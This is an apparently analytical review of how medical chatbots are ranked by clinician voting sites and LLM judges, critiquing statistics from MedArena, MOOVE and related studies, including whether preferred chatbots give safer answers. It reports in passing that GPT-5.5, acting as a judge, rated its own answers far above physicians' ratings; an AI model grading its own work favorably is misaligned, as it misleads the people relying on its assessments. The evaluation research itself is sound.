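The clinicians' W of 0.651 is good evidence of a gap between general models and clinical tools, but it doesn't show that the clinicians agreed on the best system or that Gemini is better than GPT. If every clinician had put the general models in the top three places and ordered each half of the list at random, W would have been even higher, at about 0.79.

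The high agreement on harm is also very weak evidence that clinicians would pick out the same dangerous answers. The adjusted kappa is twice the share of matching judgments minus one, so 0.86 means that raters matched 93% of the time. When flags are rare, most of those matches come from both clinicians leaving the box empty. Two raters who each flagged 4% of the answers at random would score 0.85.

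### What the reviewers objected to

The new panel met the reviewer's most serious objection. It also addressed the concern that general models might have seen the public exam questions in training, because the hospital queries had never been public. For HealthBench, the team replaced the single OpenAI grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewer replied that this was better but still circular, since the graders were also the three general models under test. The team agreed to treat the clinicians' scores as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

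The reviewer also objected that the team had queried the general models through programming interfaces but the clinical tools by hand in a browser, where hidden settings can affect the answers. The team replied that the clinical tools could only be used through a browser. The reviewer then suggested matching the answers' length or format. The team refused, because layout and length are part of what a clinician gets from each product. This is reasonable for a hospital choosing a product, but it means that readers can't tell from a low score whether the medical content was weak or the presentation was poor.

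At the reviewer's request, the team also sorted 101 notes from raters about low-scoring answers by type of problem, putting some notes under more than one heading. OpenEvidence accounted for 52 of the 153 resulting entries, including 13 of the 18 for disorganized answers. The team concludes that OpenEvidence's weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The notes only partly support this, because 15 of OpenEvidence's entries were for incomplete content and 12 were for leaving out something critical to safety. Notes were optional, so the counts may also reflect which raters were more likely to write them.

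### The dispute and the opposite result

*Nature Medicine* published the study on June 12, 2026. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence called for a retraction and a public apology. The company said that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the study's senior researcher, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. UpToDate criticized the small sample, which others could not reproduce because the team had released only some of the queries.

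OpenEvidence's main technical complaint was contamination. According to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, the company argued that other language models had already seen common benchmark questions. This is a fair criticism of the exam results but doesn't apply to the clinicians' scores. Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, found the clinician panel the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi added that such ratings favor general models because they are more fluent and conversational, which would mean the panel's scores partly measured style.

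Another blinded study soon found the opposite. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1,156 comparisons from 149 US physicians on 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. Each physician judged answers to questions from their own specialty. A system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence also came first on usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

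OpenEvidence supplied the questions, sent out the surveys and paid the physicians, though none of the researchers worked for the company. It cited the study when it presented its new model in September 2026, according to TechTarget. These ties are a reason for caution, as with CLEVER, but the team planned its analysis in advance and released the questions, answers and ratings so that others can check them.

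Gemini 3.1 Pro beat OpenEvidence in the first study and lost to it in the second, so newer versions of GPT and Claude can't explain the whole reversal. The raters differed, but so did the questions and the display. Feng and colleagues showed every answer in the same format, and two-thirds of the physicians saw only text, without citations. If a poor layout had lowered OpenEvidence's scores with the NYU team's raters, a uniform format would have removed much of that disadvantage. Nobody has given one set of answers to both panels, which would be the best way to find out how much the raters mattered.

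Feng and colleagues compared raters who had an OpenEvidence account, about 52% of the total, with those who did not. Both groups favored OpenEvidence, but raters without an account did so by a smaller margin. Hiding the chatbots' names could not prevent this difference, since regular users may be used to that kind of answer. The order stayed the same, but the size of OpenEvidence's lead depended on recruiting users and non-users in roughly equal numbers.

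The physicians agreed only moderately with each other. Two who judged the same pair of answers matched 74% to 77% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the criteria and 0.09 on ease of checking. As in the NYU study, a panel can show a clear average preference even when its members often disagree.

### Region and experience

Clinician sites often list their voters' countries as a sign of breadth, but a mixed pool helps only if each group casts enough votes to compare. *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to get enough. They asked 52 physicians to rank three answers to each of three patient questions from Reddit, one each from GPT-4, Meta AI and a verified physician who had replied on the site.

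The physicians clearly preferred GPT-4's answer to the Reddit physician's, choosing it in 78% of 150 comparisons. They preferred GPT-4's answer to Meta AI's in 57%, a margin that could easily be due to chance, even if each physician's three rankings count as independent.

The regional results are much weaker. Brooks and colleagues report that GPT-4 led in Africa, Asia and North America, while Meta AI was slightly ahead in Europe and the Americas. But the sample included only one physician from Europe and one from "Americas", a category separate from North America. The abstract gives Meta AI's average rank in Europe as 1.33 and the main text as 1.67. Both are possible averages of three rankings, and a one-place change in a single ranking would account for the difference. The abstract's figure for the Americas, 1.75, can't be the average of three whole numbers.

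Even the larger groups don't differ reliably. GPT-4's average rank was 1.59 among 13 physicians in Africa and 1.91 among eight in Asia, a gap about one and a half times its standard error. The rankings show no pattern by experience either. GPT-4 averaged 1.58 among physicians with less than five years in practice, 1.56 among those with 10 to 15 years and 1.75 among those with more than 15, but the last two groups had only six and nine members. Brooks and colleagues call the study exploratory and ran no tests between groups, which was right given how small the groups were. Their conclusion that preferences were consistent across continents goes too far, because a survey this small could have detected only very large differences.

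Suppose one group of raters prefers chatbot A to chatbot B 55% of the time and another group does so 45% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a site needs about 390 votes on that pair from each group. MedArena has about 24 votes per pair from all its members combined. MOOVE has at least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries, so it has a better chance of detecting such differences, but only for pairs that many clinicians in each group have compared.

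### Replacing doctors with language models

Language models can judge thousands of pairs of answers without the fatigue or fees of human raters. *MEDIC* (Kanithi, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) used three of them to calculate Elo ratings for answers to open medical questions. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice, once in each order. An answer won only if the judge preferred it both times, and otherwise the result was a draw. This is a good defense against favoring the answer that comes first. MEDIC had about 31,000 contests, or 200 per pair of models, which is about 20 times as many votes as MedArena had.

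The three judges produced almost the same ranking, with correlations above 0.98, so swapping one for another barely changes it. Kanithi and colleagues take this as evidence that the ranking is robust. But the correlation compares rankings built from thousands of contests, so it hides disagreement on single answers, just as Kendall's W does. The judges may also share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, and so agree on a ranking that doctors would reject. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, was also a contestant.

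Kanithi and colleagues checked the judges against one clinician, who scored answers to 73 questions from 1 to 5. On patient safety, two judges' average scores were within 0.1 points of the clinician's, and the third's was 0.36 points higher. On practicality, all three judges' averages were about one point lower than the clinician's.

The average difference between the judge's scores and the clinician's doesn't show whether they rank answers the same way. If the clinician gives two answers a 1 and a 5, and the judge gives them a 5 and a 1, the average difference is zero although the two disagree completely about which answer is better. A constant difference of one point wouldn't affect the ranking. The check also used scores for single answers, while the Elo ratings come from choices between two, and it used only one clinician. If clinicians agree with each other as little as Kremer's rheumatologists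 did, a judge that matched this clinician perfectly might still predict other clinicians' preferences poorly.

In a more useful test, Feng and colleagues had language models judge the same pairs of answers as their physicians. The models generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but not on the order of the rest. The team measured agreement on the order with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, and averaged it over the five criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 0.27 and GPT-5.5 −0.20. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much more highly than the physicians did. Combining the models into a jury gave −0.07, lower than Gemini or Claude alone. These numbers are rough, because with only four systems, swapping two neighbors in the ranking changes tau by 0.33. They are still evidence against using a language model in place of doctors when the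 systems are close.

In CLEVER, GPT-4o's choices also differed clearly from the doctors'. Kocaman and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o recognized and favored its own writing, but they report that it preferred their small model, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

Language models grade answers better when clinicians have already decided what a good answer must contain. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) used five difficult cases with 184 criteria written in advance. Three automated graders matched the experts on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 judgments about whether an answer met a criterion. Always answering "not met" would have been right only about 60% of the time, so the graders showed real skill, although five cases are a small test. Their task was much easier than that of an arena judge,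 who has to decide whether a missing warning matters more than a clear explanation, because clinicians had already given each criterion a weight.

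## How the choice of questions changes the ranking

Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B on 65% of the questions that ask for a fact to be recalled and on 45% of the questions about treatment. If recall questions make up a share *w* of the votes, A's overall win rate is

0.65 × w + 0.45 × (1 − w) = 0.45 + 0.20 × w

Chatbot A wins more than 50% of the votes only if recall questions make up more than a quarter of the set. If half the questions are recall questions, A wins 55% of the votes and leads by 35 Elo points. If only one in ten is, A wins 47% and trails by 21 points.

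Every rating is an average over some mix of questions, and the mix on a voting site depends on who uses it. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Chatbot Arena votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and AI. The chatbot rankings for topics such as home maintenance had a correlation above 0.93 with the overall ranking, but for data processing the correlation was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The model MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it had 138 wins and 30 losses.

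The difficulty of the questions affects the ranking, as does their topic. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the answers to mathematics questions, and kept the 2,143 pairs on which the two checkers agreed. In 23% of these pairs only one answer was correct, and voters picked it 74% of the time. In 67% both answers were correct, yet voters chose a winner in more than half of them, probably because they liked one explanation better. Votes on easy questions therefore mostly reflect style. As chatbots improve, both answers to a doctor's question will more often be correct, so the same mix of questions will reveal less about accuracy.

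### Questions from users or from a fixed list

MedArena's clinicians write their own questions, so the questions include new drugs and guidelines as soon as doctors start asking about them. But each question usually goes to only two of the chatbots, and a chatbot that joins late only gets questions asked after it joins. If its rating is high, that may be because its questions were easier or suited it better.

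With a fixed list of questions, every chatbot answers the same ones, new chatbots can take the same test later, and the designers can make sure the list covers rare but dangerous conditions. But the list becomes outdated, and its questions can end up in the chatbots' training data.

A fixed list also makes it easy to check how much the ranking depends on the mix of topics. *DashArena* (2026) ranks eight models on 120 tasks that involve building data dashboards, with a language model as the judge. Giving every topic equal weight swapped only two models, whose intervals overlapped. Leaving out one topic at a time changed the order of at most two of the 28 pairs of models. A clinician site could run the same check by refitting its ratings without each specialty in turn, such as cardiology or neurology. A stable result would show that the order doesn't depend on any single topic, but not that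 it would hold for kinds of work missing from the site.

Medical exams are fixed lists of questions too, and they predict performance on clinical tasks only moderately well. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) collected 702 evaluations of 85 language models from 168 studies of clinical tasks. Scores on the MedQA exam correlated at 0.59 with performance on those tasks, compared with an average of 0.81 with other medical exams. The correlation was weaker for communicating with patients, managing a case as a whole and extracting information from records.

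The 0.59 figure is rough. Two-thirds of the "clinical" evaluations were themselves multiple-choice tests, which probably makes exams look more predictive of practice than they are. Each task also compared only 3.6 models on average, which makes any correlation noisy.

Some clinical work, most clearly work with patient records, is scarce in both kinds of prompt set. MedArena excludes patient records, and the median prompt on MOOVE has 46 words, while a real record can run to hundreds of pages. A ranking based on short prompts may not hold for long ones. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) compared five older models using about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes. One version of GPT-4 was clearly first on prompts of up to 240 tokens. Beyond about 1,100 tokens, the votes no longer supported any order among the five.

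Long consultations are also scarce. Even when a MedArena clinician continues a conversation, the vote covers one sitting, not months of changing symptoms and treatment. Emergencies are even rarer. Of the 540 MOOVE prompts that Elhassan and colleagues break down by specialty, only eight are from emergency medicine and ten from intensive care. None of the emergency prompts is longer than 57 words. MedArena probably has a similar gap, since doctors don't have time to compare two chatbots' answers during an emergency.

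### Specialty winners

One way to handle mixed questions is to publish a winner for each specialty. Wu and colleagues did this for MedArena, using GPT-4o-mini to sort the questions into six groups. The last column below adds a 95% interval for each win rate.

| Specialty | Top chatbot | Wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General internal medicine | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 85 of 132 | 64% | 56–72% |
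| Cardiology | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 20 of 27 | 74% | 55–87% |
| Infectious diseases | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 20 of 30 | 67% | 49–81% |
| Neurology and neuropsychiatry | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 13 | 62% | 36–82% |
| Imaging-based medicine | GPT-4o | 16 of 24 | 67% | 47–82% |
| Other specialties | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74 of 111 | 67% | 57–75% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual margin of error when there are few votes:

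[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is missing from the main leaderboard, won 8 of its 13 neurology comparisons. The 95% interval for its win rate runs from 36% to 82%, so it could be much worse or much better than its opponents on neurology questions.

Even this interval makes the winner look better than it should, because it doesn't account for the winner being picked as the best of twelve. Suppose all twelve chatbots were equally good at neurology and each had 13 independent comparisons with a 50% chance of winning. At least one chatbot would then win eight or more 98% of the time, and nine or more 82% of the time. Eight wins is therefore no better than we would expect by chance from the best of twelve equal chatbots.

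Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes estimating the probability that a model would get the same rank on a new sample of tasks, which would be low for the neurology winner.

MedArena has too few votes in neurology or cardiology to compare the chatbots directly. About 10% of its questions are in the neurology group, which gives roughly 157 votes, or an average of 2.4 for each possible pair of chatbots. The cardiology average is 1.7. Wu and colleagues also report results only for the winner of each group. A win rate above 50% means that a chatbot does well against the others overall, but a cardiologist would need the runner-up's figures to know whether it is the best choice.

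Some questions could also fit in more than one group. The team put a question about how the brainstem gets its blood if both vertebral arteries end early under imaging, though it might well belong under neurology. With 13 comparisons, moving two or three such questions could change the winner. The five imaging questions that the team prints as examples are all text only, such as one about how long a bleed around the brain stays visible on CT, so GPT-4o's first place in imaging is not evidence that it reads scans well.

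The specialty totals probably leave out ties. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking won 199 of 300 comparisons (66%) in the four groups it leads, but its overall win rate is 58%. Neurology and imaging make up only about 15% of the questions, so the model would have had to lose nearly all its comparisons there to bring the average down that far. Omitted ties are a simpler explanation, and they would mean that the specialty win rates shouldn't be compared with those on the main leaderboard.

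Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking leads four of the six groups, as we would expect of the overall leader even if specialty made no difference. Some models may still be better in particular specialties, but we can't identify any from this table.

### GPT-4o on two clinician sites

Three chatbots appear on both MedArena's main leaderboard and MOOVE's:

| Chatbot | MedArena rating | 95% interval | MOOVE score | 95% interval |
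|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1103 | 1074 to 1138 | −0.70 | −0.82 to −0.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1007 | 959 to 1056 | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 989 | 939 to 1041 | −0.53 | −0.70 to −0.37 |

Of the three models, GPT-4o ranks first on MedArena and last on MOOVE. MedArena's ratings imply that GPT-4o would win 63% of the votes against Gemini 2.0 Flash. If MOOVE's scores are strengths in the standard Bradley–Terry formula, they imply that it would win 28%.

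Chance is unlikely to explain this reversal. The intervals for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are far apart on MOOVE and don't overlap on MedArena, and the gaps would remain significant even if repeated votes by the same clinicians had made all the intervals 50% too narrow. Chance could easily explain why GPT-4o ranks below Llama on MOOVE, where their intervals overlap. Both sites rank Gemini 2.0 Flash above Llama, so the difference that needs explaining is the order of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

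Images could explain much of the reversal, though probably not all of it. Elhassan and colleagues count images in 11.5% of MOOVE's evaluations. They report results on images of heart tracings (ECGs) for only five of the 13 chatbots. These include GPT-4o, whose answers failed on accuracy or safety 53.3% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose answers failed 37.2% of the time. If those five shared all the image cases equally, and all 13 shared the text cases equally, about half of the votes between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash would involve an image. If GPT-4o lost every image vote, its expected share would fall from 63% to about 31%. That is close to MOOVE's 28%, but GPT-4o is unlikely to lose every time given these failure rates.

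The text questions also differ. About 42% of MOOVE's prompts resemble case descriptions, while diagnostic cases make up about a fifth of MedArena's questions. MOOVE's mix also varies by specialty. Case descriptions make up 72% of its neurology evaluations but almost none of those in ear, nose and throat medicine, where 63% are questions about knowledge or guidelines. Because doctors in each specialty chose which chatbots to test, Elhassan and colleagues warn against treating their results as a direct comparison of models.

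Differences between the raters are another possible cause. MedArena's early users were mostly in the US, whereas MOOVE's more international clinicians may follow other guidelines or have fewer tests and drugs available. The chatbots may also differ. Wu and colleagues specify the November 20, 2024 version of GPT-4o, but MOOVE's table lists only "GPT-4o", which could mean any of several versions.

These causes can't be separated using the published figures because the sites differ in all of them at once. GPT-4o's score could be lower on MOOVE because the raters there prefer shorter answers or because the questions are harder, and the final ratings would look the same either way. Refitting MOOVE's ratings to its text-only votes would remove one cause without new data. Separating the effect of the raters from that of the questions would require both groups of clinicians to judge the same saved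 answers to questions from both sites. The questions would be the likely cause if GPT-4o did badly on MOOVE's questions with both groups, and the raters would be if it did badly with MOOVE's clinicians on both sets of questions.

### Five rankings instead of one

If rankings change with the questions and voters, a site could publish several. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious case for this in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. They analyzed 89,193 Chatbot Arena votes with a winner and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to all the votes and 388 more to groups of votes defined by language, language family, task, or a combination of these.

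The order varied widely between language families. The top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average, and Grok-4, third overall, came last among speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa. Grouping votes by task alone helped much less, since a ranking for a single task predicted votes on that task about as poorly as the overall ranking did. If the same is true in medicine, separate rankings for French and English questions could be more useful than ones for cardiology and neurology. The MedArena and MOOVE papers sort questions by specialty but not by language.

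Some of their other evidence against a single ranking is weaker. They calculate that about 72% of the votes cancel out, because each is matched by an opposite vote on the same two models. But canceled votes alone aren't a sign of conflicting groups, since just as many can cancel when every voter is drawn from the same population. If model A is rated 100 points above model B, about 64 out of 100 voters will prefer A. The 36 votes for B then cancel 36 of the votes for A, so 72% of the votes cancel.

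They also describe the top 50 models as statistically indistinguishable, because first and 50th place are only 50 points apart on the live website, which they say means the leader would beat the 50th model just 53% of the time. On the usual Elo scale, a 50-point gap means a 57% win rate. In the ranking they fitted themselves, the two places are 268 points apart, which means an 82% win rate.

One solution is to pick a small set of rankings that together "cover" most votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the actual winner at least a chosen probability of winning, such as 65%. A computer starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes until it reaches a target. Five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, while the overall ranking alone covered 21% at the same threshold.

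This comparison makes the set of five look better than it is, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five gets it right. Two forecasts for a fair coin, one giving heads a 90% chance and the other giving tails 90%, together cover every toss but are useless for predicting the next one. In the same way, two rankings that strongly disagree about A and B will together cover any vote between A and B, whichever wins. One set of five that the computer chose for the 65% threshold consists of the rankings for Thai prompts, creative prompts in Dutch, mathematics in Japanese, code in Arabic and specialist knowledge in Romanian. An English-speaking cardiologist would have no obvious reason to choose any one of these over the others.

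A fairer test would fix in advance which ranking applies to which question and then use those rankings to predict new votes. Moondra and colleagues matched each group with its own ranking, but they tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, and a full ranking of 52 models has 51 gaps to estimate, so it can fit 50 votes almost perfectly even if they are mostly noise. Groups of randomly chosen votes produced less extreme ratings than the language groups did. If the random groups were as small as the language groups, this is good evidence that language matters.

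Small groups of votes also leave gaps in the comparisons. Among votes on creative writing in Italian, one model from Meta beat GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI's o3 beat a model from Amazon. The fitted ranking put all four in order, although nobody had compared either model in the first pair with either model in the second.

### Too few votes for many rankings

Avelar Menendez and colleagues show how uncertain narrow rankings are, even on a very large site. They used the same collection of Chatbot Arena votes, but only for ten popular models and ten overlapping categories of prompt. They calculated 95% intervals for each model's rank rather than its rating.

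The top model often changed from one category to another, but the leader was undisputed in only one of the ten, where Grok-4 came first on prompts that asked for something very specific. Qwen-Max came first in mathematics, with an interval from 1st to 7th place. In creative writing it came sixth, with an interval from 1st to 10th, so the votes gave no information about its position.

Some specialists did stand out when the team combined categories. Grok-4 was clearly last of the ten models on complex coding tasks and clearly first on creative tasks. An overall ranking would hide this difference from a buyer who needed only one of the two. This suggests that specialists exist, but that it takes a great many votes to tell them from models that scored well by chance.

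Clinician sites have far too few votes to rank chatbots reliably within each specialty. Detecting a 55% win rate for every pair of twelve chatbots takes roughly 8,600 votes under favorable assumptions, so the same test in six specialties would take about 52,000, or 33 times MedArena's total. MOOVE has more votes, but they are spread across 76 specialties, which leaves about 350 per specialty and fewer than five per pair of chatbots.

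A hospital could instead reweight the existing votes to match its own questions. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose topics, set their importance and see how the ranking changes. But the uncertainty in the votes remains. If a neurology clinic gave half the weight to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 13 neurology comparisons, those comparisons alone would give the model's weighted win rate a margin of error of 13 percentage points.

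One remedy is to pull each topic's win rate toward the chatbot's overall rate, with a stronger pull when the topic has fewer votes. Jung and colleagues use a version of this. Suppose a chatbot wins 55% of its votes overall and 8 of 13 in neurology. Adding 20 imaginary neurology votes at the overall rate gives 19 wins in 33, or 58% instead of 62%. With 1,300 real votes, the same 20 imaginary ones would barely change the rate. How many to add depends on a judgment about how much win rates differ between specialties, but a site with enough topics can estimate the number from its data.

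Another option is to keep a single list but change how the site builds it. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of users rank six chatbots in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The Bradley–Terry model puts a, b and c in the top three, although 40% of users like those three least. The paper proposes that, for any chatbot outside the top *k*, at most 1/*k* of users should prefer it to every chatbot in the top *k*. Here 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of the top three, so f would have to move into the top three.

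This would suit a hospital that can offer its staff several chatbots. It works without sorting users or questions into groups, but the site has to ask each user for several comparisons. MedArena's clinicians cast an average of 4.4 votes each. The mathematical guarantee is also loose, since for choosing a top *k* it allows about 16 times the 1/*k* limit, which is more than 100% of users on any list of twelve chatbots. In experiments based on Chatbot Arena data, the method did much better than its guarantee.

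A buyer may also want to know how a chatbot would rank in an untested specialty. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) calculates a range for that rank from the model's ranks on other tasks. More tasks allow a more reliable range. With MedArena's six groups, a useful range is guaranteed to contain the new rank only about 66% of the time, if each group's own ranks have the usual 95% intervals. With MOOVE's 76 specialties, the guarantee could exceed 90% if each specialty had enough votes. The guarantee also assumes that the new specialty resembles a random draw from the old ones, which is doubtful for an emergency department when the existing prompts are mostly short questions from calmer parts of the hospital.

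## Whether preferred chatbots give safer answers: the MOOVE study

Even if a hospital's own doctors rank chatbots precisely, using their own questions, the hospital may not know whether the top chatbot is the least likely to harm a patient. MOOVE can test this because its clinicians grade answers as well as vote on them. Elhassan and colleagues analysed 26,804 votes on 13 chatbots by more than 736 clinicians and concluded that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but their data support a narrower conclusion. When clinicians graded one answer as safer than the other, they almost always voted for it. However, the chatbot with the highest preference score also had the highest rate of harmful answers.

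### Cases written to catch a chatbot out

MOOVE comes from LiGHT, a lab at the Swiss technical university EPFL. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's questions as adversarial vignettes, short hypothetical cases that clinicians write to test a chatbot's limits, sometimes with a trap. Clinicians compare two anonymous answers and can call them equal. They also grade the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy, harmlessness, clarity and completeness.

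Elhassan and colleagues count a grade of −1 or lower as a failure, so failures range from a notable omission to dangerous advice. Because many of the cases are meant to be hard, the failure rates are probably higher than they would be on a typical day's questions.

The lab also develops medical chatbots, called Meditron, and tests them on MOOVE. A Meditron model appears in 785 of the 1,325 pairs of answers that at least two clinicians reviewed. At CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, 241 clinicians wrote more than 3,700 vignettes and contributed over 12,500 evaluations. The project used these evaluations both to train and to test a Meditron model. Training on clinicians' evaluations may improve a chatbot's chances of winning their votes more than it improves its safety. A platform that uses evaluations for both training and testing should at least keep the training cases apart from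 the test cases, as Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues did for their newer models.

An earlier workshop paper, *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues), reached the same conclusion from 18,685 votes. It used the same platform and nearly the same number of clinicians, so the later paper extends that result rather than independently confirming it.

### The favorite had the most harmful answers

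The chatbot that clinicians liked best failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its graded answers, the highest rate in the study's table of models. Elhassan and colleagues contrast it with a more conservative chatbot that failed in 7.2%. This gap of 10.8 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since it would be statistically significant even with only 100 independent answers from each chatbot.

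The safer chatbot still ranked second by preference, which limits how much the contrast counts against preference voting. A hospital that chose it over the top-ranked chatbot would have had a 60% lower rate of harmful answers and still had a chatbot that clinicians liked. These two results show that chatbots ranked next to each other by preference can differ greatly in safety, but not that safety gets worse as preference rises.

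The paper's table lists twelve of the 13 models. Across those twelve, the correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is about −0.06, which is practically no relationship. A figure in the same paper gives a correlation of −0.61. That correlation supports the headline claim that preferred chatbots give less safe answers only if it relates preference to harmlessness grades. If it relates preference to failures, preferred chatbots failed less often, which contradicts the claim. Twelve models are too few to settle the question, since the 95% interval around −0.06 runs from about −0.61 to 0.53.

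The failure rates are also hard to compare because the chatbots faced different cases, and only some chatbots received ECG images. Suppose chatbot A gives harmful answers to 6% of text cases and 40% of ECGs, while chatbot B does so for 8% and 50%. A is safer on both, but if a fifth of its cases are ECGs and B gets none, A's overall failure rate is 12.8% and B's is 8%. Votes between them are less distorted because both chatbots answer the same question. If clinicians reward safety, A will win more votes than B despite its higher overall failure rate. A table of chatbots could then show no relationship between preference and safety even though every voter cared about safety.

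However, the favorite received no image cases, so images can't explain its 18.0%. Its text cases may have been harder than other chatbots' cases. A fair comparison would give both chatbots the same cases, but there is little evidence of this kind. On ECGs, Gemini 2.0 Flash failed less often than GPT-4o and had the higher preference score. This suggests that preference and safety can go together when the cases are alike, but it comes from only one pair of chatbots.

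An outside study gives some support to the headline finding. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes a physician-led test in which four chatbots answered the same 222 questions from patients. Claude gave unsafe answers 5% of the time, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B did so 13% of the time. On MedArena, GPT-4o ranked second by preference and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked second to last. The questions and raters were different, so this comparison is only suggestive. The failure rate also depends heavily on how failure is defined, since 21.6% of Claude's answers were "problematic" in some way but only 5% were unsafe.

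### Risky specialties and long cases

Elhassan and colleagues found that failure rates varied widely across specialties. They call the worst areas "no-go zones" that a single ranking hides. The last column below counts answers that failed on accuracy, harmlessness or both.

| Specialty | Answers | Accuracy failures | Harmlessness failures | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology ECG | 1,226 | 86.9% | 24.4% | 89.9% |
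| Pathology | 1,360 | 36.2% | 31.2% | 38.2% |
| Diagnostics | 52 | 32.7% | 25.0% | 34.6% |
| Reproductive health | 2,084 | 2.9% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| Endocrinology | 218 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| General surgery | 41 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The MOOVE study labels the last column "dangerous", which is too strong for ECGs. About 65% of the ECG answers were inaccurate, but clinicians did not grade them as harmful. In pathology, by contrast, about four in five of the inaccurate answers were also harmful.

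The ECG row also conflicts with the table of models, where five chatbots failed on accuracy or harmlessness in 35% to 53% of ECG cases. No average of those rates can reach 89.9%, so the two tables must cover different answers or count failures differently. Either way, the chatbots often failed on ECGs, but the rate could be anywhere from a third to nine in ten.

The low rates need caution too. Surgery had no failures in 41 answers, but its true rate could still be as high as about 7%, which is above the rate for reproductive health. The 0.3% for endocrinology would be less than one of its 218 answers, so it must be a percentage of something else, perhaps individual grades.

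Endocrinology may also look safe because its questions were simple. Its 29 prompts averaged 15.5 words, and none exceeded the platform's average of 57, while all ten intensive care prompts did. A chatbot that handles one-line questions about hormones could still do badly with a complicated diabetic patient. Elhassan and colleagues warn against reading the table as a list of inherently dangerous specialties, and note that the riskier ones tended to have more ambiguous cases.

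Answers to longer cases failed more often. Clinicians graded 22.0% of answers to shorter cases as failing on harmlessness, compared with 36.9% for longer ones. Accuracy failures rose from 23.7% to 38.7%. The chatbots were hardly more cautious on longer cases. They refused to answer about 1.5% of the time in both groups and referred the user to more urgent or specialized care only slightly more often.

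The pattern differs between specialties. In infectious diseases, the mean harmlessness grade was 1.58 for cases of up to 57 words, 0.22 for medium cases and −0.19 for those over 114 words. In geriatrics, it was slightly higher for long cases (1.22) than for short ones (1.04). Length is probably a proxy for other kinds of difficulty, such as several diseases at once or a missing test result, which vary by specialty.

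Here too, the reported rates are less reliable than the direction of the difference. Every chatbot in the model table fails on harmlessness at most 18.0% of the time, yet the failure rate is above 22% for both short and long cases. These figures are inconsistent unless the analyses use different answers or definitions. Similarly, referrals to other care occur in 1.1% to 1.4% of answers when the study groups answers by case length, but in 5.1% to 7.5% when it groups them by answer length. Grouping the same answers differently can't change the overall rate that much.

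### Do clinicians reward long, unsafe answers?

Winning answers on MOOVE were systematically longer than losing ones. Long answers also failed on harmlessness more often than short ones (49.7% against 22.6%). Clinicians therefore seem to be misled into preferring long answers that are less safe.

The link between length and harm comes from comparing answers to different questions, so it doesn't show that clinicians who prefer longer answers are choosing the more harmful ones. Suppose easy questions get answers of about 200 words, of which 10% are harmful, and hard questions get answers of about 400 words, of which 40% are harmful. Longer answers would then be harmful more often overall. But within each question, the longer of the two answers could still be safer, perhaps because it includes a warning that the other leaves out. A clinician who always chose the longer answer would then be choosing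 the safer one. To find out, someone would have to compare the longer and shorter answers to the same question and count which are harmful more often.

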